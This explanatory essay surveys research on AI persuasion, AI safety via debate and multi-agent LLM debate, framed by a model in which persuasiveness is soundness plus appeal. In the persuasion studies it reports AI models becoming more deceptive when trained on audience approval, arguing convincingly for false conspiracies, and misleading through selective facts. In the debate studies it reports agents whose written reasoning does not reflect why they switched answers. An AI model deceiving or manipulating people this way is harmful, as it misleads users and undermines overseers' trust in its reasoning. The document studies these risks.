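Suppose an argument's persuasiveness, *P*, is the sum of its soundness, *S*, and its appeal, *A*:

*P* = *S* + *A*

Appeal is everything besides soundness that makes an argument persuasive, such as a vivid story or a confident tone. Soundness is a matter of degree here, since an argument can have one shaky premise or several. Soundness and appeal are independent and normally distributed with a mean of 0. The standard deviation is 1 for soundness and σ for appeal.

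If we know only how persuasive an argument is, our best estimate of its soundness is

*P* / (1 + σ²)

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a more general version of this formula for AI systems that optimise an imperfect score. The more arguments vary in appeal, the less of an argument's persuasiveness we should attribute to its soundness.

On average, the most persuasive of 100 arguments is about 2.51 standard deviations above the mean in persuasiveness. One standard deviation of persuasiveness is √(1 + σ²), so the winner's expected soundness is

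2.51 / √(1 + σ²)

The expected soundness of the most persuasive argument is about 1.8 if appeal varies as much as soundness (σ = 1), and about 0.8 if appeal varies three times as much (σ = 3). Picking the soundest argument would give 2.5, and picking at random would give 0.

| Arguments to choose from | Winner's soundness (σ = 1) | Winner's appeal (σ = 1) | Winner's soundness (σ = 3) | Winner's appeal (σ = 3) |
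|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 4.4 |
| 100 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 0.8 | 7.1 |
| 10,000 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 1.2 | 11.0 |

Choosing from more arguments still makes the winner sounder, but when appeal varies a lot, it increases the winner's appeal much more. With σ at 3, going from 100 arguments to 10,000 adds 3.8 to the winner's appeal and only 0.4 to its soundness.

Persuasiveness is also a worse guide to soundness among arguments that have already persuaded many people. With σ at 1, the correlation between persuasiveness and soundness is 0.71 across all arguments, but only about 0.30 among the most persuasive 1%. Those arguments are all about equally persuasive, so the small differences between them are weak evidence of which are sound. Someone who only hears arguments that have already won over many people should therefore be wary of trusting whichever convinces her most.

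### When the winner is worse than average

So far, choosing the most persuasive argument beats choosing at random. That can change if appeal comes at the expense of soundness. Suppose the clerk has ten hours to prepare his speech. Each hour he moves from checking the ledgers to polishing a story lowers the speech's soundness by one unit and raises its appeal by two, so the speech becomes one unit more persuasive. If several clerks divide their time differently, the most persuasive speech will be the least sound.

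In general, if *r* is the correlation between soundness and appeal, the link between persuasiveness and soundness becomes negative when

1 + *r*σ < 0

With σ at 3, the link becomes negative once *r* is below −1/3. If *r* is −0.5, the most persuasive of 100 arguments has an expected soundness of about −0.5, which is worse than a random choice, and for the most persuasive of 10,000 it falls to about −0.7. With σ at 1, the link can weaken to zero but can't become negative.

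The link can also reverse if unsound arguments vary more in their appeal. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) points out that the world constrains true claims, while someone making a misleading argument can choose whatever form suits them. Suppose sound arguments have an average persuasiveness of 1 with a standard deviation of 1, and unsound ones have an average of 0 with a standard deviation of 2. In a random pair of one sound and one unsound argument, the sound one is more persuasive 67% of the time. But the most persuasive of 50 sound arguments scores about 3.2 on average, compared with 4.5 for the most persuasive of 50 unsound ones. An audience that usually prefers the sounder of two arguments can therefore still prefer the unsound one when it hears only the most persuasive of 50 from each group.

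In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) study best-of-N selection, in which an AI system generates N answers and returns the one with the highest score. They prove that if the scores are noisiest for the worst answers, a large enough N can do worse than picking at random. If the noise is normally distributed and doesn't depend on quality, the quality of the chosen answer keeps rising with N. If the noise instead produces occasional enormous errors, quality rises at first and then falls back towards the average, because an extremely high score is then almost certainly the result of such an error. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) describes a case in which maximising the score minimises the goal it stands in for.

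These outcomes are possible but may not be common. When Gui and co-authors examined real AI answers to problems with checkable solutions, they found that a larger N rarely made the results worse, and only in computer programming. But they tested scores that were meant to track quality, while a propagandist's score only has to track persuasion.

### What AI adds

A human campaigner can try out several speeches and keep the most persuasive one. AI makes this much easier, since it can generate many versions, tailor them to each listener and learn from the results. It can also do this in conversation, where people normally get to ask questions and object.

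Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested a selection process very close to the one modelled above. In their study, 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 AI models, and the researchers measured how far people's agreement moved on a 100-point scale. In one test, the AI wrote at least 12 possible replies at each turn, and a second model chose the one it predicted would be most persuasive. With openly available models, this added 2.3 percentage points to the persuasive effect and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points, so the link between persuasiveness and accuracy was slightly negative.

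Telling models to fill their replies with facts and evidence worked better than telling them to use stories or moral appeals. It moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. But it made some of the most persuasive models less accurate. For one version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate under this instruction, compared with 78% under the others. Giving the AI information about the listener added about 0.4 points, much less than many people had feared.

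The false claims may not have been what persuaded people. When Hackenburg's team told one model to make up information, the model made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Perhaps a model that tries to produce 25 factual claims instead of 10 runs out of accurate ones. That would resemble the clerk who neglects his ledgers, except that the AI is short of good evidence rather than time.

Learning from an audience can have a similar effect. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small AI models to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. Another AI played 20 audience members who chose between pairs of messages, and the researchers trained each model on its winning messages. Deceptive or harmful content became more common in nine out of ten comparisons, despite instructions to stay truthful. The share of social media posts containing disinformation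 rose from 1.7% to 4.8% for one model but fell for the other. The audience saw only the messages, so a made-up detail counted against a message only if it sounded wrong.

### AI against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with 56 expert debaters, including four world champions. The debaters helped choose the issues, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They shifted people's views by 8.3 points, and AI shifted them by 4.6 points more. Coaching the debaters, which included practice against the AI, narrowed the gap only slightly.

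The AI did no better than the coached debaters when the researchers held it to human length and speed. It normally wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. The limits also cut the number of checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, and the number of accurate claims explained 75%. Thirteen groups are too few to conclude much from the difference between those percentages, but listeners also seemed unable to notice errors, since the share of claims that were false was almost unrelated to whether they thought their partner had lied.

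Someone who changes her mind after hearing 37 relevant factual claims may be reasoning well, provided the claims are true. Otherwise, she is like the listeners who heard the clerk read from forged ledgers.

AI also did better at getting people to act. People who talked to AI gave about 21 pence more of a £1 bonus to Save the Children than people who had an unrelated conversation, while those who talked to professional canvassers gave 7 pence more. Five to ten months after the political conversations, however, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the researchers could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect. A later donation decision showed no effect from either AI or the canvassers.

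### Arguing for true and false conclusions

These experiments mostly concerned political opinions, which have no agreed right answers. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) instead studied conspiracy theories, which are usually false. Each of the 3,996 American participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then talked to an AI that argued either for or against it. A fact-checking system rated 91% of the theories in the first three experiments as false.

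A version of GPT-4o without its safeguards lowered belief in the theory by 12.1 points on a 100-point scale when it argued against the theory, and raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for it. The ordinary version did about as well in both directions. People also rated the AI's arguments as stronger when it argued for the theory.

Truth still had some advantages. When the AI argued against the theory, belief moved by 40 points or more in 16% of people, compared with 7% when it argued for the theory. In a later experiment, people who heard the case against a theory became much less willing to post in its favour, while hearing the case for it had a much smaller effect on posting. Correcting the AI's false claims afterwards also brought belief below its starting level.

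The researchers then told the AI to use only accurate arguments. It could still lower belief in the theory by 11.0 points, but could raise it by only 4.6. The increase was smaller partly because in 15% of conversations the AI did not argue for the theory as instructed, and often argued against it. When it did argue for the theory, it could mislead by picking suggestive facts and leaving out their context. So an argument can be unsound even if every claim in it passes a fact-check.

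### Moving people's moral principles

In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested moral persuasion by setting up one version of GPT-4o to argue from moral rules, such as never intentionally harming someone, and another to argue from consequences. In the first experiment, 124 people judged 20 moral dilemmas. A week later, they each discussed the same dilemmas with one of the two versions and judged them again.

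Each version moved people towards its own principle. Afterwards, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in how much weight they gave to rules and by 0.98 in how much they gave to consequences. Two weeks later, the differences were still 0.53 and 0.73. But people saw the same 20 dilemmas each time, so some may have remembered their earlier answers.

A second experiment, with 274 Americans, also asked about 11 proposed policies, including legal euthanasia and mandatory vaccination. Lyu and his co-authors estimate that the rule-based AI lowered support for nearly all of them by making people care more about rules, even though it never mentioned the policies. The AI that argued from consequences had no such effect. The conversations could also have influenced support in other ways, so these estimates don't show that it fell overall.

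Both groups discussed the same dilemmas, but their views moved in different directions. An observer who knew only that the AI had persuaded them couldn't tell which principle, if either, would hold up under careful examination.

### Sounding right and arguing by the rules

In *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (2026), Robinson, Williams and colleagues asked whether debaters who sound persuasive also argue well. They built PERSUASIO, a platform that runs political debates under formal rules and labels each sentence as a move, such as making a claim, asking why, giving a reason or conceding. A debater loses by conceding the opponent's original claim or withdrawing their own.

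Thirteen computer science students and nine AI setups took part in 192 debates about healthcare, immigration and welfare policy. The researchers ranked the debaters by their wins under the rules. They also collected 9,702 judgements from people who read short excerpts from two debates and said which speaker was more persuasive.

The nine AI setups took the top nine places on impression. Under the formal rules, a student came first and students took five of the top ten places. The AI that ranked first on impression came thirteenth under the rules, and the student who ranked last on impression came tenth. Giving the models helper agents and a database of arguments generally improved their impression ranking but didn't reliably help them win.

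The experiment gives good evidence that readers prefer the way AI argues, but much weaker evidence that AI argues badly. The formal ranking is a poor measure of soundness because each AI debater decided for itself whether it had conceded, so one that refused to concede could outrank one that admitted a mistake. The rules also included no check on whether premises were true. Only 36 of the debates were between a student and an AI, and Robinson's team didn't test whether the two rankings differed by more than chance.

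### Why truth might still win

The blogger and psychiatrist Scott Alexander made a well-known case for argument in *Guided by the Beauty of Our Weapons* (2017). He calls logical debate an asymmetric weapon because, under good conditions, the side that is right can produce better evidence, while violence and stirring rhetoric work equally well for either side. He admits that persuading people through debate is slow and that the conditions may never be ideal.

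In the model, even a weak asymmetry could be enough for the sounder side to prevail over many exchanges. With σ at 3, the sounder of two arguments is the more persuasive one about 60% of the time. If the same side were sounder in 101 separate exchanges and won each with that probability, it would have about a 98% chance of winning a majority. But this assumes that differences in appeal unrelated to soundness average out across exchanges. They won't if one side can choose its most persuasive argument from thousands each time and the other can't.

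In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013), Alexander describes being convinced by a fringe account of ancient history, then equally convinced by the rebuttals, and then by the replies to those. He concludes that people who can't assess the arguments in a field are often right to ignore them. So his asymmetry depends on listeners who can recognise better evidence.

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested persuasion using puzzles about science, logic and probability. In their final experiment, human persuaders succeeded 65% of the time when arguing for the right answer and 33% when arguing for a wrong one. AI persuaders succeeded 78% and 63% of the time, respectively. The smaller gap for AI may be due to chance, but it would also be expected if people struggle to defend a falsehood and AI doesn't.

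Across all four experiments, AI succeeded 81% of the time when arguing for true answers and 71% when arguing for false ones. The advantage of true answers nearly vanished among people who were 50% confident in their original answer, and reached about 17 points among those who were 90% confident. It came mainly from people who were confident in a correct answer. True answers may therefore have the smallest advantage on the questions where people most want advice.

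People learned to distrust an AI that was always wrong, but only when researchers told them the correct answer after each conversation. Without that feedback, the AI still persuaded them 48% of the time. Nobody can give such feedback on a moral question like whether flogging is wrong.

Hugo Mercier, whose experiments showed correct answers spreading through discussion, doubts that mass persuasion works well. In an interview with 80,000 Hours that predates most of the AI persuasion experiments, he said that people who can't argue back tend to ignore messages they disagree with. AI's persuasive effects fade over several months, which fits his view. The participants in the AI experiments had also signed up for paid surveys, and it is unclear how many people would otherwise choose to spend 15 minutes discussing policy with a chatbot.

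But Mercier also thinks people are much more open in conversation, where they can raise objections and hear replies. Until recently, a campaign could not have such conversations with millions of people. A chatbot can answer each person's objections, so it may get past the scepticism that protects people from advertisements and speeches.

### Debate before a judge

If one persuasive AI can mislead people, a second AI could try to expose it. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed this in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two AI systems argue for opposing answers in front of a human judge, who rewards the winner. Irving and his colleagues hoped that lying would be harder than refuting a lie, because a liar has to defend every part of a false story, while the opponent needs to find only one weak point.

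Their first experiment used images of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that could see only six pixels. It was 59% accurate when the pixels were random and 89% accurate when the debaters chose them. But in the first tests of written arguments, Alicia Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that reading arguments for and against an answer didn't help people with hard questions about a story they had little time to read.

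Debate helped judges more in later experiments. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Julian Michael and colleagues had skilled human debaters argue about stories that the judges couldn't read in full. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate, and 74% after talking to a single expert who might be arguing for the wrong answer. Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) used AI debaters, and human judges were right 88% of the time, up from 60% without help.

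Khan's team selected replies for persuasiveness, as Hackenburg's team later did, but found that this made the judges more accurate. Their debaters faced an opponent, and a tool confirmed which quotations came from the story. Under the model, both features should make it harder to win on appeal alone.

Zachary Kenton and colleagues (2024) found that debate helped AI judges when the debaters had read something the judge hadn't, but that results were mixed on mathematics, programming and logic. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) found that models preferred to defend the side the judge already favoured. The models were more persuasive when they argued for what they believed, but their arguments against their own beliefs tended to get higher ratings for quality.

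The hardest problem is a flawed argument so complex that no one can find the flaw. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described it in 2020 after running debates between people. Suppose a dishonest debater argues for a false conclusion in 100 steps, each of which looks 99% certain. The honest debater knows that the conclusion is wrong but can't find the mistake. If only one step is wrong, a judge who checks a step at random has a 1% chance of finding it. The judge can't reject all long arguments either, because some are correct.

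Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras (2025) designed a form of debate that avoids the problem in some cases. They proved that an honest debater can win without much more computing power than the opponent, as long as small errors in estimating how likely each step is to be true don't change the conclusion. Many moral arguments probably don't meet that condition. A speaker could lead the town in small, plausible steps from fining thieves to punishing people who seem likely to steal, and listeners might disagree about which step was wrong.

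Researchers could measure accuracy in these experiments only because the puzzles and stories had right answers. A moral debate can still expose forged evidence or show a judge what else a premise commits her to. But if she starts from the premise that her grandparents were right about thieves, the debater who quotes them best may win, whether or not they were right.

### Proofs that don't have to persuade anyone

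In mathematics, people can sometimes check an argument without relying on a judge's impression. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) reports that on 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He had found it with Claude, an AI made by his employer, Anthropic. The proof was 17 million lines long, far too long for anyone to read, but it was written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks that every step follows from earlier ones. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day, after several independent checks (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

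A confident tone has no effect on whether Lean accepts a proof, so the appeal term in the model is zero, and an AI can search through millions of attempts without drifting towards ones that merely look right. Lean checks every step, so it catches false ones even in a long argument. People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the Riemann hypothesis, but that is a much smaller job than judging the proof.

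A programmer could also write the clerk's argument in Lean, which would verify that his premises about needless pain and fines imply that flogging is wrong. Lean would also verify the opposite conclusion if given the premise that thieves deserve as much pain as possible. It can't check factual premises against the court ledgers or determine which moral premises people would keep after examining them. Mathematicians mostly agree on their assumptions before an argument begins, but moral arguments are often about the premises themselves. When a moral argument weighs one consideration against another, someone also has to decide how much each counts.

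### Asking AI for help with moral questions

Some people hope that AI will help us work out what we would value if we knew more and thought more carefully. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI and philosophy, has warned for years that this could go wrong even if nobody intends harm. In *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety* (2018), he suggests that an AI trying to help could produce moral arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive. If it keeps looking for the arguments its user finds most convincing, it may end up searching for weak points in her judgement.

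Dai also worries about people who use AI to deliberately change others' values, and thinks they have an advantage over anyone trying to stop them. They can easily measure success by checking whether the target has adopted the new view, so an AI can learn manipulation by trial and error. Defenders have to tell manipulation apart from useful discussion, which has no simple measure. Experiments so far support his first point, since researchers have already trained AI on measured changes of opinion.

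*Morality is Scary* (2021) adds that many people hold their moral views partly because those views win them status. They may not want an AI to find mistakes in their views, and might ask it for better ways to defend them. Lyu and his co-authors worry that a company that gives its AI moral principles to make it behave well could also be changing its users' principles without telling them.

Someone who consults an AI about a moral question could ask it to argue for each side as forcefully as it can. If she agrees with whichever side she heard last, her agreement is hardly evidence for either. If only one side convinces her, that is somewhat better evidence, although she would still need to check the facts that side relied on. The people in Lyu's experiments heard only one side, so they could not make this comparison.

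## What changes an AI agent's mind in debate

AI systems also argue with each other. In some debates, two systems argue and a judge decides. Multi-agent debate has no judge, and each agent (a running copy of an AI model) both speaks and listens.

In the usual procedure, which Yilun Du and colleagues introduced in 2023, each agent first answers a question alone. It then reads the other agents' answers and reasoning before answering again. After two or three such rounds, the most common answer becomes the group's answer. The agents can all be copies of one model, because a model picks its words partly at random, so it may answer the same question differently each time.

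Most researchers use questions with known answers, which let them judge whether an agent that changes its answer has improved. The ball in the bat-and-ball puzzle costs 5 cents, so an agent that switches from 10 cents to 5 has corrected a mistake, and one that switches from 5 to 10 has made one. If an agent switches from "flogging is acceptable" to "flogging is wrong", we can't tell from the switch alone whether it improved.

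### Changing an answer alone

Agents also change their answers when nobody has tried to persuade them. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave exam questions to five copies of GPT-4o and studied the questions on which the copies disagreed. When the researchers simply asked the agents to reconsider, 37% of answers changed. In a separate test, agents saw the others' answers without reasons. Of the answers that had stayed the same after reconsideration, 29% now changed to another agent's answer.

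Those 960 changes included 349 corrections, 295 new mistakes and 316 swaps of one wrong answer for another. When agents reconsidered their answers without debating, they made 727 corrections and 452 new mistakes. This resembles guided variation, since the agents reworked their answers without learning from anyone. Researchers who don't measure the effect of reconsidering will credit the debate with changes that would have happened anyway.

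### Deciding while reading

*Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) compared debate with a control in which the same agents reconsidered alone for the same number of rounds. Its 2,400 questions covered knowledge and reasoning, morality and policy, and safety. Of these, 1,700 had a reference answer, although on some moral and safety questions this was a judgement or a desired behaviour rather than a fact. Each debate involved three copies of the same small open model, which was Qwen3.5-9B, Llama-3.1-8B or Gemma-4-E4B.

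The agents normally wrote out their reasoning before giving an answer. The researchers made them answer right after reading the other agents' messages, before they wrote anything. The table shows how often this forced answer matched the one they gave after writing out their reasoning, among agents that changed their answer.

| | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| After reading other agents' messages | 65.4% | 52.4% | 48.5% |
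| After reconsidering alone | 22.3% | 35.4% | 12.6% |

So in about half or more of the cases where an agent changed its mind, the reasoning it wrote after reading its peers came too late to have caused the change. Haidt thinks people often make moral judgements in the same way, judging first and reasoning afterwards. Someone who reads the transcript to find out what persuaded an agent could easily be misled.

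This doesn't show that the agents ignored the arguments. A model processes a whole message before it writes its first word, and it may evaluate the argument during that step. Similarly, a person can see that the ball costs 5 cents while someone is still explaining why, and put the explanation into their own words later.

Another of the team's experiments suggests that the arguments did matter. It measured how much a message raised the probability of the other agent's answer relative to that of the reader's own answer. With Qwen, the bare answer raised this ratio about 1.8-fold, while the reasoning without its final line raised it about 3.7-fold. On moral and policy questions, reasoning accounted for 66% to 70% of the two effects combined in all three models. These figures probably overstate the effect of the reasons themselves, because reasoning usually reveals the answer it leads to.

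### Reasons, wrong reasons and padding

Agents show content bias when they adopt an answer because of the argument for it, but they may instead be responding to how the argument looks. In *Reasoning or Rambling?*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) had one model argue for a wrong answer to a model that had answered correctly. The first model persuaded the second 46% of the time with a plain message and 66% when the message included its written-out thinking. When the researchers replaced the thinking with meaningless padding of the same length, the rate was still 62%. Repeating the conclusion over and over worked best, at 71%.

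Substituting a different model's thinking about the same question cut the success rate to 32%, perhaps because that thinking supported a different answer. So messages seem to have been less persuasive when they contradicted themselves, but whether they contained reasons seems to have made little difference.

Hao and colleagues came closer to running the test proposed for the judge's speech, which changes the argument but keeps the conclusion the same. They told each agent that it had previously chosen the right answer, then showed it a message from one other agent arguing for a wrong one. The table shows how often the agents adopted the wrong answer.

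| What came with the wrong answer | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 64% | 20% | 23% |
| A claim that it was correct | 65% | 24% | 38% |
| General remarks that solved nothing | 78% | 12% | 36% |
| Plausible but wrong reasoning about the question | 87% | 37% | 54% |

The researchers picked questions on which GPT-4o had seemed easy to mislead, so its high figures don't describe ordinary debates. Comparing the kinds of message within each column is more informative. Empty remarks helped persuade GPT-4o but made DeepSeek more resistant, while wrong reasoning about the actual question worked best on all three models. It was also the longest kind of message, which may explain part of its success. Still, these agents seem to respond to content, much as the people who heard forged ledgers did.

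### Who is speaking

To test for prestige bias, Batra and colleagues kept the other agent's message the same but described the agent as either a tenured professor in the field or an ordinary member of the public, with a strong, poor or unknown track record on similar questions. The table shows the factor by which each change in the description multiplied the probability of the other agent's answer relative to that of the reader's own answer.

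| Change in the description | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| From member of the public to professor | 1.1 | 1.0 | 2.2 |
| From poor to strong track record | 1.8 | 2.4 | 6.7 |
| From no description to professor with a poor record | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Track record mattered more than credentials in every model, and a professor with a poor record was less persuasive than an agent with no description. In dual-inheritance theory, this means success bias was stronger than prestige bias. That seems sensible, since a record on similar questions is better evidence than a title. But the agents knew the record only from the researchers' description, and a dishonest agent could claim a good one. People in Mercier's experiment with squiggly lines were warier of records they had only read about.

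The agents also favoured their own words. When the researchers labelled another agent's message as the reading agent's own earlier answer, the same ratio rose two- to fourfold. This preference should slow the spread of any new answer, whether right or wrong.

### How many agree

In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) ran debates in groups of three agents drawn from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Agents were most likely to abandon a right answer when no other agent in the group shared it. They changed more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right, the opposite of what Hao and colleagues found. Mistral-7B answered only about a third of the general-knowledge questions correctly when it worked alone, so many of these agents were debating with peers that were usually wrong.

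An agent that gives in when outnumbered isn't necessarily showing conformist bias, since copying someone at random also tends to favour the majority. Batra's team found that when three agents split two to one and later became unanimous, they settled on the majority's answer in 73% to 83% of cases. If each agent had simply copied one of the three previous answers at random in each of three rounds, the majority's answer would still have won in about 73% of the groups that became unanimous.

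Hao and colleagues have better evidence. They showed agents four answers from peers and varied how many were right. The agents answered correctly 14% of the time when one of the four was right, 61% when two were and 89% when three were. Copying a peer at random would have produced a correct answer 25%, 50% and 75% of the time. The agents therefore did worse than random copying when the right answer was in the minority and better when it was in the majority, as conformist bias predicts. The 61% for an even split suggests that right answers also had a small advantage regardless of how many peers gave them.

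### Why talking adds so little to voting

A majority vote can be more accurate than individual answers, even without debate. If three agents are each right 60% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right about 65% of the time. To measure what debate adds, researchers have to compare it with a vote rather than with a single agent.

In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) compared debate with voting on seven sets of questions. Five copies of Qwen2.5-7B averaged 77% correct when they voted on their first answers and at most 74% when they debated. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 72% and 70%. Debate beat the vote on some sets, including professional medicine for Qwen.

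Choi and colleagues also proved that, in a simple model, debate leaves an agent's expected chance of being right unchanged. In their model, an agent's belief works like a tally. Suppose each agent's tally starts with six points for the right answer and four for a wrong one, so it answers correctly 60% of the time. It then sees three answers, including its own, and adds a point for each. On average 1.8 of the three are right, so its expected belief in the right answer becomes

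(6 + 1.8) / (10 + 3) = 0.6

If all three answers are right, the agent's belief in the right answer rises to 69%, and if all three are wrong, it falls to 46%. These changes cancel out on average in every round, so mathematicians would call the process a martingale.

The proof assumes that each agent is exactly as likely to be right as the average agent it hears from. It also assumes that agents count answers and ignore the reasons for them, which rules out content bias. So the theorem shows that debate must involve more than counting answers to help, but it can't show that arguments are useless. In the experiments, the agents' average accuracy hardly changed from round to round. That fits the theorem, but it would also happen if good arguments corrected about as many agents as bad ones misled.

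### Three agents, one opinion

In experiments by Batra's team, debate was more accurate than voting by 1.2 points for Qwen and Gemma and by 0.5 points for Llama, though the difference for Llama may be due to chance. But all three agents agreed on a wrong answer more often after debating than after reconsidering alone, by 3.1 points for Qwen, 3.6 for Gemma and 7.4 for Llama.

A vote helps because one agent's mistake can be outvoted, which can't happen if everyone makes the same mistake. If ρ is the correlation between the agents' being right, three agents are worth

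3 / (1 + 2ρ)

independent voters. This is 3 when their mistakes are unrelated and 1 when they are always right or wrong together. On questions where the agents had disagreed at first, three agents were worth only 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters after twelve rounds of debate, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 after twelve rounds of reconsidering alone.

A low figure is not necessarily bad, since agents who had all been persuaded of the truth would also be right together. But it means that three agents agreeing after a long debate is hardly stronger evidence than one agent's answer. The newcomer whose ten neighbours all heard about flogging from the same judge is in a similar position.

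### Puzzles on which debate helps

Debate looks much better in *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* by Wu, Li and Li (2025). Their agents solved puzzles in which some characters always tell the truth, some always lie and one may do either. The agents discussed the characters one at a time and could revise their views after each discussion. The groups solved 17% of the four-character puzzles before debate and 69% afterwards. On eight-character puzzles, the share solved rose from 3% to 36%.

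These puzzles suit argument well, because anyone can check whether a proposed solution contradicts what a character says. The right answer also spread through discussion among students in Lyon who worked on puzzles of this sort. But Wu and colleagues didn't test agents that went through the characters one by one alone, so some of the improvement may have come from working more slowly, and the experiment can't show how much.

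The agents varied greatly in their ability to resist a wrong majority. When they shared the majority's mistake about a character, Gemini 2.5 Flash ended up with the right answer 34% of the time and GPT-5-mini 30%. The weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did so only 3.6% of the time in one of the groups.

### Opinions that barely move

Recent models mostly keep their initial views when they debate questions with no right answer. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026), groups that included GPT-5.6, Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling discussed 50 survey questions about politics and society. Agents chose the same option before and after the discussion in 92% to 97% of comparisons.

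The agents' comments on each other's arguments were much easier to change. When Qian told the agents to look for common ground, 71% to 96% of replies expressed strong agreement with the previous message, compared with 10% to 19% when he told them to challenge it. Judging the debates by these comments would greatly overestimate how much the agents were persuading each other or how deeply they disagreed.

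Many of these agents agreed from the start, so they had little to argue about. Qian therefore secretly told some agents to oppose what they had just read. Agents who received these opposing replies still changed their option only 7.7% of the time, compared with 6.4% in the ordinary debates. Qian suggests that agents with the same information have little to teach each other, and that debate might have more effect if they had different information.

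Zhao and colleagues, by contrast, found agents easier to persuade on matters of opinion than on exam questions. But they used older models, and often tried only to move an agent from supporting or opposing a claim to being neutral.

### Remedies

The remedy that takes the least computation is to skip the debate and count the agents' first answers. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) tested this on questions about how real events had turned out. A vote weighted by each model's confidence was right 83% of the time, compared with about 76% after the models had discussed the questions. In Hao's experiment, debate and a vote among agents that had reconsidered alone were both right 77% of the time, but debate used 57% more text.

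Mixing different models should help if they make different mistakes. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) found that in weak groups of small models, a vote without any debate was 10 to 20 points more accurate than the best member. But different models often share mistakes. In the study of real events, the correlation between their errors was 0.53 to 0.69. By the formula above, three such models are worth only about 1.3 to 1.5 independent voters, even before they debate.

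Debate in groups that mix different models has had uneven results. Wu and colleagues found modest gains from diversity among strong models. In Wynn's experiments, a group with two copies of Llama and one of the weaker Mistral lost about 8 points on both commonsense and general-knowledge questions, while a group with one copy of each of the three models gained 5.6 points on general knowledge.

A majority vote also discards the right answer when only a minority of agents give it. *Minority Sentinel* (2026) studied a mixed group in which majority voting was right 74% of the time. Siding with the minority whenever it was right would have raised this to 84%, but that requires a way to recognise the better answer. Choi and colleagues instead made agents favour the majority's answer during debate. This raised Qwen's average accuracy from 73% to 76%, still slightly below that of a plain vote.

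Showing track records clearly changes whom agents listen to, but Batra and colleagues didn't test whether it makes groups more accurate. It might, if the records were true and covered the kind of question being debated. Letting agents see how confident the others were had no clear effect on accuracy in the study by Wu's team.

Instructions have worked poorly. Wynn and colleagues told agents that they would receive a payoff for each correct answer and should maximise it, but the agents abandoned right answers about as often as they did without this instruction, and in many cases more often. The payoff was only described in the prompt, so the result doesn't show what would happen if developers trained agents with real rewards for resisting bad arguments. When Hao's team urged agents to think independently, the agents adopted fewer wrong answers from their peers but also fewer right ones, and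 accuracy did not measurably improve.

Zhao and colleagues had more success with a prompt that told agents to look for unsupported claims. But on the exam questions, the listener always started with the right answer and the persuader always argued for a wrong one, so refusing to change one's mind would have looked like good judgement. The same problem affects their finding that models are harder to mislead when they think before answering. A fair test of either remedy would also include persuaders who are right.

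### From small models to the strongest

Most of the detailed evidence comes from models with 7 to 10 billion parameters, which are far less capable than the best models. Some of these weaknesses probably shrink as models improve. On Wu's puzzles, the stronger models resisted wrong majorities much better, and empty remarks that swayed GPT-4o backfired with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Zhao's team also found that weaker models were easier to persuade.

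There is less reason to expect debate itself to become more useful. Choi and colleagues repeated part of their experiment with a 32-billion-parameter model, and debate still did no better than a vote. *Stance Entropy and Judge Evaluation in Multi-Agent Debates* (2026) tested the newer GPT-5-mini on a legal task. A single agent was right 83% of the time, while three debating agents were right at most 81% of the time.

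None of these experiments used the most capable models of late 2026. They may be better at spotting bad arguments, but copies of one model will still tend to miss the same errors. A stronger model could also write wrong arguments that are harder to refute, although Zhao and colleagues found that a persuader's ability made little difference on simple questions. The next experiment should test strong models on questions they often get wrong, because nearly perfect scores could hide how much the agents still copy each other's mistakes. It should also include a control in which each agent reconsiders its answer alone.

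## Moral views in groups and populations of AI agents

Moral debates between AI agents have no agreed right answers, but researchers can still learn something about why a verdict changed. For example, they can change the order of the speakers but not the dilemma. If the verdict changes, moral reasons alone can't explain it.

### Discussing whom to sacrifice

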